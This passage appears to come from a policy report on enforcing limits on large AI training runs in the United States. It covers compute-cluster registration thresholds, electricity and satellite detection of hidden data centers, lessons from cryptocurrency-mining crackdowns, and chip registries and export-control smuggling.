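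Suppose inspectors following up a tip find 29,000 H100s in a former warehouse. If the owner had no duty to register, it could say it was using the chips to answer customers' requests, and the government would have to prove that it was training a model. With a registration requirement, the failure to register would itself be illegal, whatever the chips were used for, and a count of the chips would be most of the evidence a prosecutor needed.

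Registration by lawful owners also narrows the search. If lawful owners had registered 950 of a region's 1,000 buildings with suspiciously large electricity use, investigators could start with the other 50. But if some of those owners had misread the rules and left 200 of the 950 unregistered, investigators would have 250 buildings to visit, nearly all with innocent owners.

### What the federal government required

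The United States briefly had the beginnings of such a register. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or had shown an intent to. These companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the finished parameters, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. The department was also to require any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

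Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the first duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The second applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to keep industry ready to support national defense. Commerce first used this power for AI on 26 January 2024, by sending out a mandatory survey. Three days later, Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, described the start of the scheme, mostly in terms of safety tests. The survey went to companies that Commerce had already identified as developing or planning such models, so even with a full response it would have missed owners the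 department hadn't heard of.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have made the survey a standing requirement. Unlike the proposed checks on cloud customers, it covered Americans. Anyone who planned a run above 10^26 operations within six months, or planned to acquire a cluster above the threshold, would have had to notify the department at the next quarterly date. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. After a first notice, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters, so a firm hiding new activity would have had to lie repeatedly. This requirement would not have applied to a firm that had never filed.

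This calendar suited an industry survey better than a ban. A firm that decided on 16 April to start a run immediately could have finished it 89 days later, the day before the next notice was due on 15 July. It would have had to report the run only after the model existed. Large clusters usually take longer than three months to plan and build, so notice of the hardware would more often arrive in time. For a monopoly, Congress could require owners to register a cluster before switching it on.

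Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is wide given that the department had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, but it may have wanted to avoid revealing what the companies had said.

The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed a new order that called for an AI action plan within 180 days and set up a process for undoing actions taken under the old one (Route Fifty, *Trump signs AI executive order*, 2025). The new order contained no replacement for the cluster reports.

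A later president could use the Defense Production Act again if Congress keeps it in force. But Commerce justified its rule by the military's need for private companies' models, and it wanted to know whether the government should encourage more of them. A monopoly would have the opposite aim, so a new statute would be a safer basis for a register.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, doesn't fill the gap. It regulates developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, so it wouldn't cover a company that owned a huge cluster but claimed to train nothing large on it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the law's main requirements as transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million.

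### Where to set the threshold

The 2023 order set its threshold for reporting clusters at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. On a strict reading it might have been nearer 50,000, because an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Either figure is well above the 29,000 H100s that can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A cluster just below 100,000 could finish the same run in 29 days, so a company could have had enough chips for a reportable run without having a reportable cluster. That did little harm while the government relied on developers to report their own runs, but a register meant to catch dishonest developers would need a lower threshold.

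The threshold should be the smallest number of chips that could complete a forbidden run in the longest time a violator would plausibly take. At 40% utilization and a maximum duration of one year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP gives a threshold of about 7,900 H100s, and a limit of 10^24 gives 79. The table below shows what a cluster just under various thresholds could train. Its last column gives the largest number of clusters of that size that American owners could form, assuming they hold a million H100s.

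| Registration threshold (H100-equivalents) | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) | Largest run in one year (FLOP) | Most possible registrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 10,000 |
| 16 | 5.5 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 62,500 |

Each tenfold cut in the threshold makes the largest run that could go unregistered ten times smaller and allows up to ten times as many registrants. The number of registrants would be lower if companies concentrate their chips in a few big clusters, and higher if the country has more than a million H100-equivalents.

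The last row is the threshold in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, about 6,300 times lower than the order's. They set it so low because they want to prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and to require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Sixteen H100s would not exceed the threshold but would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so regulators would still rely on owners to report some of the smaller runs. Three linked servers with eight H100s each would exceed it, so an American register at that level would include many universities, hospitals and startups with no prospect of building a frontier model.

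The paperwork would be tolerable. If 62,500 owners each spent two hours a quarter on a simple form, that would be eight hours a year per owner and 500,000 hours in total. Commerce expected its 2024 rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Honest mistakes would be a bigger problem. If 5% of owners failed to register through ignorance or carelessness, a register meant to cover 100 clusters would omit five, while one meant to cover 62,500 would omit more than 3,000. With that many innocent omissions, an undeclared cluster would be weak grounds for suspicion, whereas it would be strong grounds if there were only five.

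*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticizes the use of computing thresholds. Computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but this is a stronger objection to the ban than to the register. If Congress defined a forbidden run by its FLOP, an inspector would need to know who had enough chips to carry one out.

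For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, a registration threshold of several thousand H100-equivalents would cover any single site that could finish a run that large within a year. Lowering the threshold tenfold, to about 800, would leave some margin in case a developer split the run between sites, and would keep the number of registrants manageable. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same margin would require a threshold of eight chips, which is a single server.

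### Counting memory as well as speed

The thresholds so far measure only speed, which gives an advantage to owners of older chips. During training, the chips must hold the model's parameters and a lot of working data in memory, so a site's total memory limits the size of the model it can train alone. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, is less than a third as fast, but one version has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Fifty of these A100s count as just under 16 H100-equivalents, so they would not have to be registered under the treaty draft. But they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s.

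Rahman therefore proposes that owners register any site that exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s in either speed or memory. The change targets developers who spread a run over many small sites. Rahman's simulation suggests that the change would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator would need roughly five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. These estimates extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and Rahman does not claim that the rule would make evasion impossible.

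He expects little burden on anyone else, because ordinary research workstations and eight-chip servers fall below the memory limit. This is true of H100 servers but not of newer ones. By his figures, the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks have 192 gigabytes each, so seven of them exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Eight would also exceed the speed limit. Either threshold would soon cover single machines unless the government raised it as chips improved, and raising it would allow larger training runs on unregistered machines.

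Memory would matter less for an American register with a threshold of 1,000 H100s. A cluster of that size has 80,000 gigabytes, so memory would not be its owner's main constraint.

### What counts as one cluster

An owner could also avoid registering by arguing that it had two small clusters instead of one large one. The 2023 order counted machines together only if they were in a single data center and were connected, directly or through other machines, at more than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster split between two data centers would therefore have counted as two, however fast the connection between them.

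The 2024 proposal dropped the single-site condition but raised the minimum link speed to more than 300 gigabits per second. Rahman says links of at least 400 gigabits are standard in modern data centers, so most new AI clusters would have qualified. But on a literal reading, an owner who connected its machines at 200 gigabits would not have had to declare a cluster, even with 200,000 chips. The slower links would make training less efficient, but a violator might accept that.

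A simpler rule would count every chip under the same ownership or control and ignore the links. This would bring in companies with many separate small sites, but each could file one declaration listing them all. The rule would not stop a violator from dividing the chips among firms with different nominal owners.

### Registers of large electricity users

Congress has drafted a rule of this kind for electricity. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. The bill is meant partly to protect other customers from the cost of supplying data centers. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that some of these protections apply to computing loads of 20 megawatts or more. The bill adds together sites under common ownership or control, and counts phased projects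 at their expected final size. Section 2114 would separately require reporting on data centers' electricity demand.

Twenty megawatts would supply about 16,700 H100s, enough for a 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP training run in 100 days. The 2023 order's threshold of 100,000 H100s corresponds to 120 megawatts. A list of sites above 20 megawatts would therefore include much smaller sites than the federal government's AI register would have. It would also include cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud hosting sites, and would give each site's power in megawatts rather than its number of chips.

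Section 2114 exempts computing equipment that is ancillary to a facility whose main purpose is some other commercial or industrial activity. This exemption spares a factory that runs its own servers, but it could also give a violator a reason to put AI chips inside a factory.

A second proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts, whether single facilities or connected groups, to report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the agency would first ask an operator that had not reported to do so, and could impose a penalty only if no report arrived within six months of the due date. A cluster that started up just after one annual deadline could therefore operate for 18 months before its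 owner faced a penalty. In that time, a site just above the 50-megawatt threshold could complete five 100-day training runs of about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP each, and a larger site could use more compute in each run.

The agency would publish the reports except for confidential business information, whereas Commerce would have kept its AI reports confidential. Publishing them helps make the register complete, because neighbors, competitors and local journalists can notice missing sites. But it also gives spies and saboteurs a list of targets, so a government might publish only the locations of sites that are already well known.

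Some existing rules have very different cutoffs. Since 2025, Texas has had special grid connection rules for customers that want 75 megawatts or more, enough for 62,500 H100s. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report energy data annually to a common database. That is enough for about 400 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 72 days. The European cutoff would be low enough for almost any limit that Congress is likely to choose, but most data centers on a US register that used it would have few or no AI chips.

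Lists like these could also help measure how complete a register of AI clusters was. Suppose the register had 180 sites, utilities independently identified 150 sites that should be on it, and 135 appeared on both lists. The register would contain 90% of the sites the utilities identified. If it covered the rest equally well, the true total would be about 180 ÷ 0.9, or 200 sites, and the register would be missing 20.

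That calculation assumes that a site missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. The assumption is reasonable for owners who forgot to file. But a violator that generated its own power and misdescribed its building would try to stay off both lists, so more than 20 sites could be missing, and the extra ones would be those the government most wanted to find.

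## Could electricity use and satellite images reveal an unregistered site?

A firm that keeps its cluster off every list can choose the location, the building and the source of power, but it still has to power the chips and get rid of their heat. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site big enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days gives off about 35 megawatts of heat day and night.

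### What a data center looks like from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the most detailed public account of how to recognize these sites. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps an open catalog of large AI data centers, and its analysts look for three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top; rows of diesel backup generators; and an electrical substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large hall with trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. Images with 50-centimeter pixels are enough for most of this, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers only become distinct below about 30 centimeters.

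The cooling equipment also roughly indicates the site's size. Epoch AI counts the fans, measures their diameter, and estimates the cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. Its model gives 210.5 megawatts for one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which comes to 212 megawatts at three gallons a minute and 4.4 kilowatts per ton of cooling.

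Few estimates are that close. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so an owner who declared 10,000 chips but held 13,000 would probably go undetected. Satellite images are more useful for finding undeclared buildings than for finding extra chips in declared ones.

Some sites lack the usual features. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A violator could also leave some features out on purpose. A secret site could do without backup generators, which keep customers' services running through a power cut, because a training run can restart from its last saved version. It may not need its own substation either, since a load of 10 megawatts can often connect to ordinary local lines. Cooling is the hardest feature to omit.

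A firm can hide a data center's cooling, but with difficulty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions building underground, pumping heat into a large body of water, and putting the data center inside a power plant. Removing 10 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes a flow of about 240 liters a second. In the United States, returning that much warm water to a river requires a discharge permit, so the firm would either leave a public record or break a second law. A power plant would be better cover, since it already gives off heat and has its own substation. But its operator would have to take part, and the plant would sell less electricity than its fuel use implied.

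Heat and fan motion can also show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt unit at a data center in Vineland, with a reported start date of October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were installed but uniformly cold, so SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded that the unit wasn't running. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, an entry on an 82-megawatt site in Virginia, analysts judged one building operational because its fans had left colored motion traces in a satellite image. The analysts already knew the location of both sites.

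### What utilities and permit offices already know

An agency looking for a site's address could start with records that others already keep. Electric utilities meter large customers every 15 minutes or every hour for billing. Grid operators get readings every few seconds, but generally for a whole substation or line rather than each customer. Local authorities hold building permits, and air regulators hold permits for diesel generators and gas turbines, which often state the number of machines and the capacity of each. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists some registers that anyone can search, including the Environmental Protection Agency's facility registry and those of California's air districts.

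Hourly readings can show whether a site's electricity use is high and nearly flat, as a data center's is. Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night, but many other customers have the same flat pattern as data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten list cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories, and say a 10-megawatt site would also blend in with large hospitals and university campuses. More frequent readings might reveal the type of work, but that is mainly useful at a site the agency has already found.

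An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how many inspections screening might require. Suppose utilities reported 2,000 unregistered customers with steady loads of 5 to 20 megawatts, one of which was a secret AI site. A screening method that caught 90% of AI sites and wrongly flagged 5% of other customers would flag about 100 customers without AI sites and, most likely, the secret site. Inspectors could visit them all in a few weeks. If the law covered much smaller runs and the list had 100,000 customers with loads of around 100 kilowatts, the same method would wrongly flag 5,000.

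Wasil and colleagues assumed that a foreign government might have to get grid data by espionage. An American agency could ask the utilities for it, within whatever limits the courts set on searching meter data. But a violator can keep its electricity use out of the utilities' records by generating its own power.

On-site generation used to be unusual enough to attract attention. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of the year still planned to run entirely off the grid, and that combining grid and on-site power was becoming more common. The cost of generators wouldn't deter anyone who could afford the chips. At an illustrative $1,000 per kilowatt, generators for a 10-megawatt site would cost $10 million, compared with about $260 million for its H100s.

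Generating 10 megawatts on site at 40% efficiency takes about two million cubic feet of gas a day, roughly what 10,000 homes use, and a gas company would notice a new customer of that size. The turbines also need an air permit and are visible from above. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's analysts used public satellite images to identify gas turbines in Mississippi that partly powered xAI's Colossus 2 data center, across the state line near Memphis. So when a site generates its own power, the evidence mostly comes from the gas company, the air regulator and satellite images instead of the electric utility. Gas taken directly from an oil well, which some cryptocurrency miners use, is an exception because it never passes through a gas company's meter.

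### What Epoch AI's catalog covers

Epoch AI's catalog is the closest thing to a real search. Its analysts usually start with a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database, then use images and permits to pinpoint the site and estimate its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch had found held 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about three million.

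The catalog gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so many of the missing chips are in buildings that nobody had tried to find. The 15% share is therefore not a detection rate, and it has since risen with more work. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, across 86 sites. By 6 November the estimate was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. At the end of that month, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment.

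No published figure gives the catalog's share of US capacity alone, but we can estimate a ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States. If every site in the catalog were American, it would cover 45 ÷ 72, or about 62%, of US capacity. An older dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the US share at about 75%, which would lower the ceiling to 60%. The true figure is lower because some of the sites are abroad, and the wide confidence interval makes these estimates approximate.

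The catalog could also overstate what a search for violators would achieve, since hardly any of these owners were hiding. Several had announced their sites, and some had published the power capacity or the number of chips. The sites that analysts found with little help are better evidence. After news reports that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned free, low-resolution images of the county for newly cleared land, then recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

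Both cases involved huge new buildings of a familiar type. A firm that moved into an existing factory would not clear any land, and its building would not match a known data center design. To measure a detection rate properly, testers would need a complete list of the data centers in a region. They would have analysts search the region without seeing the list or any news coverage, then count how many data centers the analysts found.

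The images would be affordable. The Federation of American Scientists gives commercial prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $15, one set of images of the 48 contiguous states would cost around $115 million, less than the computing for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP. Finding enough people to check what the software flagged would be harder than paying for the images.

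### Where detection from above breaks down

The smallest site such a search could find is usually given as about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten trace that figure to one 2025 study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed the only four below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

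Four sites are too few to establish the program's limit. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. A better program, a more patient analyst or an intelligence agency might do better. But the owners in the sample weren't trying to hide their sites. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

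Cooling equipment is also a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere near 10 megawatts. Large cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they look out of place on a small building. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those over 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Almost all of the country's nearly six million commercial buildings are in the smaller group, so 3% is still more than 150,000. But most of those have a modest unit on the roof rather than a row of tall towers on the ground. A careful violator could get around this test by renting a building ten times larger than it needed, where the towers would look normal.

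The table below applies the conversions used so far, 1.2 kilowatts per H100 and 40% utilization, to sites of different sizes.

| Power of the site | H100s | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) | Largest run in one year (FLOP) | Typical cooling seen from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 83,000 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | Long rows of towers or chillers |
| 10 MW | 8,300 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
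| 1 MW | 830 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel |
| 0.1 MW | 83 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Ordinary packaged air-conditioning units |

A site just under 10 megawatts could therefore complete a run of roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is three times the limit in the House bill, so satellite images alone would not be enough to enforce it. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is borderline. An image search should find a site that completes the run in 100 days but might miss one that takes a year.

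Newer hardware hasn't changed the conversion much. Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's catalog, has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment that matches the speed of 1.475 million H100s, or 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, which brings the total to between 1.0 and 1.3 kilowatts.

Sites below 10 megawatts are hard to identify because many other buildings look similar. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning like the units on the outside of that container. Ordinary data centers can also be mistaken for AI sites, especially older ones that run websites or company databases. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts worldwide, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. An old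 data center is also a good place to hide a training run, because its owner can replace ordinary servers with AI chips with little change to the building or its power contract.

### What happened when governments looked for hidden miners

Nobody has yet had to search for a hidden training run, but several governments have searched for hidden cryptocurrency mines. Bitcoin miners use specialized chips to make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and a correct guess earns a reward. Like AI chips, these chips run constantly and give off heat.

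Electricity use has exposed many cryptocurrency mines. Malaysia's energy ministry reported in 2025 that the national utility had found nearly 14,000 premises mining cryptocurrency with stolen electricity since 2020. A utility can find theft by comparing the electricity it sends into a neighborhood with the total on the customers' meters. But a firm that pays its bills creates no such gap, and electricity is a small enough part of the cost of AI training that stealing it would be foolish. The Malaysian count is evidence that utilities can find theft at thousands of small sites, but it is little evidence of whether they would notice a customer that appears honest.

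Investigators can also mistake the source of a building's heat. In 2021 police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit that they thought was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat from the building. They instead found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin.

Something like half of China's Bitcoin mining survived or returned after the government banned it in 2021, even though the government controls the main power companies. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where mining takes place from the internet addresses of miners who join pools to share their rewards. It put China's share of world mining at 44% in May 2021, when the crackdown began, zero in July and August, 22% in September, and 21% in January 2022. World mining that January was about as large as before the ban, so China's mining had fallen by about as much as its share.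 The Centre thought it likely that many miners had never stopped and had used foreign relay servers to hide their location for a while.

That is discouraging, but mining is much easier to hide than a training run. Mining machines work almost independently, so an owner can put ten in each of a hundred basements and lose hardly any output. A conventional training run needs its chips close together on fast links, and those chips are far harder to replace than mining machines if police seize them. Many of the largest Chinese mines did close or move abroad, which fits the idea that only big sites are vulnerable. The Chinese experience would be a closer guide to AI if developers learned to train large models across many small sites.

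Another difference works against the government. Researchers could measure the surviving miners only because miners connect to public pools. A secret training run has no reason to connect to anything outside, so a government that failed to find one might wrongly conclude that its ban was working.

### Federal surveys of electricity use

The United States has had trouble measuring the electricity used even by cryptocurrency miners, who had little reason to hide. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics office, identified 137 mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, including sites of up to 500 megawatts. Its estimate of mining's share of national electricity use in early 2024 ranged from 0.6% to 2.3%.

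To get better numbers, EIA obtained emergency clearance in January 2024 for a mandatory six-month survey of commercial miners. This let it skip the usual public comment period. The mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council sued, and in late February a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. EIA then agreed to abandon it, destroy the answers it had received, and start again with public comment. The dispute was about whether there was a genuine emergency, so it didn't settle whether the government may ask such questions. But it suggests that an agency should have its reporting rules in place well before it needs the data.

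Data centers have so far been treated less strictly. On 25 March, EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies, with web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each about the energy sources, electricity consumption and characteristics of at least one site. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had urged a mandatory annual survey, EIA confirmed that answering was voluntary.

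Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) reported in April that EIA planned a mandatory survey after the pilots, which were due to finish by 30 September, and that this time the survey would go through public notice and comment. It would help an agency learn what lawful data centers look like in the meter records and how much electricity use in each region was still unexplained. But like Commerce's survey of AI developers, it would miss owners the agency hadn't heard of. A better design for finding unauthorized runs would also ask electric and gas utilities to list every large, steady load and the customer's stated business.

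## Could every advanced chip be accounted for?

A firm that avoids every survey and disguises its building still has to get its chips from someone. A chip registry, an official record of who holds each advanced AI chip and where, would start by recording that transaction. If the registry were complete, an agency could look for chips missing from their recorded locations instead of searching for suspicious buildings.

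### From the factory to the data center

Someone could make a record at each step from an H100's design to its resale. Nvidia designs the chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers, cuts them into separate chips, and joins each chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC dominates packaging as well as fabrication, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. The finished chips go to a server maker, which typically puts eight H100s in one machine. The servers go to a data center, directly or through a distributor, and their owner may use them, rent them out or eventually sell them secondhand.

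| Step | Who has the chip | What to record | How the record could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC | Number of working chips made for each customer | A front company places the order |
| Packaging and testing | Mostly TSMC | A serial number for each chip | Someone sells chips written off as defective |
| Server assembly | Many server makers | Which chips are in which server, and who ordered it | The buyer is a shell company |
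| Distribution | Distributors and resellers | Every sale, reported by both sides | A reseller invents a customer |
| Installation | Data-center owner | Address and cluster | The owner moves the servers later |
| Use | Owner or tenant | Who controls the computing | The tenant sublets it |
| Disposal | Recyclers and secondhand dealers | Proof of destruction | The owner reports working chips as scrap |

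The first two steps are the easiest to police because few companies carry them out and their reports can be checked against their suppliers' records. An H100 carries five working stacks of memory, so the 145,000 H100s used for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP contain 725,000 stacks, which only three companies could have supplied. A factory that understated its output would need the memory makers to understate their deliveries too.

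Most of these plants are in Asia, which is why treaty proposals would send inspectors there. A domestic registry could work without those inspectors. Nvidia is an American company, so Congress could order it to report the serial number and first buyer of every chip. Customs officers could check the serial numbers when servers entered the country.

That approach works less well for companies that design chips for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with almost 4 million H100-equivalents of its own chips, about a fifth of the world total. Google installs most of them in its own data centers, so there is often no sale to record. The government would depend on Google's inventory and check it against what TSMC had made for Google.

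The small number of manufacturers isn't much help once the chips are assembled into servers. The 145,000 H100s fill about 18,000 servers, and a dealer can resell each server separately. TSMC's records can't show where any of them went, so the registry would need a report of every later sale.

Leasing separates a chip's owner from its user even without a sale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. A registry of owners would therefore leave out two of the firms best able to train a rival to the government's model. The registry would also have to name tenants, and cloud companies would have to update it whenever a large lease changed.

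Chips that companies bought before the registry began would be missing from it unless their owners declared them. These older chips become less important for frontier runs as newer chips get faster. But if the legal limit stays fixed, they would matter until they wore out, because 2,900 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

### How many chips have a known owner

Epoch AI has produced the nearest thing to a worldwide count of frontier AI chips. In the figures Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

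These figures appear to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents and about 25% of the world total. The 3.36 million held by others could carry out 23 runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those could still carry out about seven such runs, or more than 340 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

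A violator would have to bring enough of those chips together, and many are probably in small lots abroad. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of recently delivered capacity ended up in the United States, which suggests a US stock of about 14.5 million H100-equivalents. If a registry covered 99% of that stock and one firm held the remaining 145,000, that firm could do a frontier run without using a registered chip. The gap would be harmless if thousands of careless owners held them instead. The agency can therefore infer little about the risk from the share of chips missing from a registry unless it also knows how concentrated they are.

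Even the count of 15.7 million "traced" chips is a statistical estimate. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' figures and capital spending to estimate what the largest companies bought, without records of individual chips. For chips Google designed itself, the confidence interval runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million gap is almost ten times the 145,000 H100-equivalents needed for a frontier run, so Google could have put that many in a secret building and the estimate would look the same.

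The count is also getting old. The ownership data in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* end in the fourth quarter of 2025, when Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024. The total has almost certainly grown a lot since. Epoch AI's data-center catalog covers 15.7 gigawatts, an estimated 45% of world capacity. If every site were as efficient as Colossus 2, that would imply a world total of roughly 40 million H100-equivalents. Older equipment uses more power for the same computing, which would lower the estimate, and the 45% is very uncertain.

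Five companies hold 71% of the stock, so a registry could cover most chips by auditing those companies' inventories. This concentration is less useful for catching violators, because a forbidden run could use the remaining 29% or chips that one of the five had declared.

### Where paper controls have failed

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and enforcing those rules has been the main practical test of tracking chips through documents. Exporters have to establish who the buyer is and where the chips are going, but it is much harder to check what happens after delivery. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that export officials had no way to get accurate and reliable information about where chips were deployed.

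The most damaging alleged failure happened at the factory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Fabrication is the most concentrated step in the supply chain, and TSMC's production records would have included every one of those chips. If the allegation is true, TSMC could have all those records without knowing who was really buying. Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence in tracking new chips is therefore justified only if somebody checks the customers as carefully as the chips.

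Other chips were reportedly diverted after a legitimate first sale. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* relays reports that Chinese companies obtained over $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months, and says that US officials were examining Malaysia and Thailand as possible transit points. At $31,000 each, $1 billion buys about 32,000 H100s, slightly more than a 10^26 FLOP training run needs. Smugglers probably charge more and sell a mix of models, so the real number may have been lower. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* reproduces advertisements for H100s posted openly on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

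Authorities have also been slow to resolve suspicions about individual companies. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, in 2024 over whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department now leads the case, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Megaspeed says it is a legitimate company that follows the law. A frontier run takes a few months, so a two-year investigation could lead to punishment but wouldn't stop a violator from finishing the model.

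In November 2026, Commerce responded to the wider problem by also requiring licenses for advanced chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

A violator inside the United States would in some ways have an easier task than these smugglers. A sale between American companies normally needs no export license, so it doesn't leave even the weak paper trail that licensing creates, and the chips don't have to cross a border to reach a secret building. But American resellers would have to answer subpoenas, whereas front companies in several countries can delay investigators for years.

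### Checking location by signal delay

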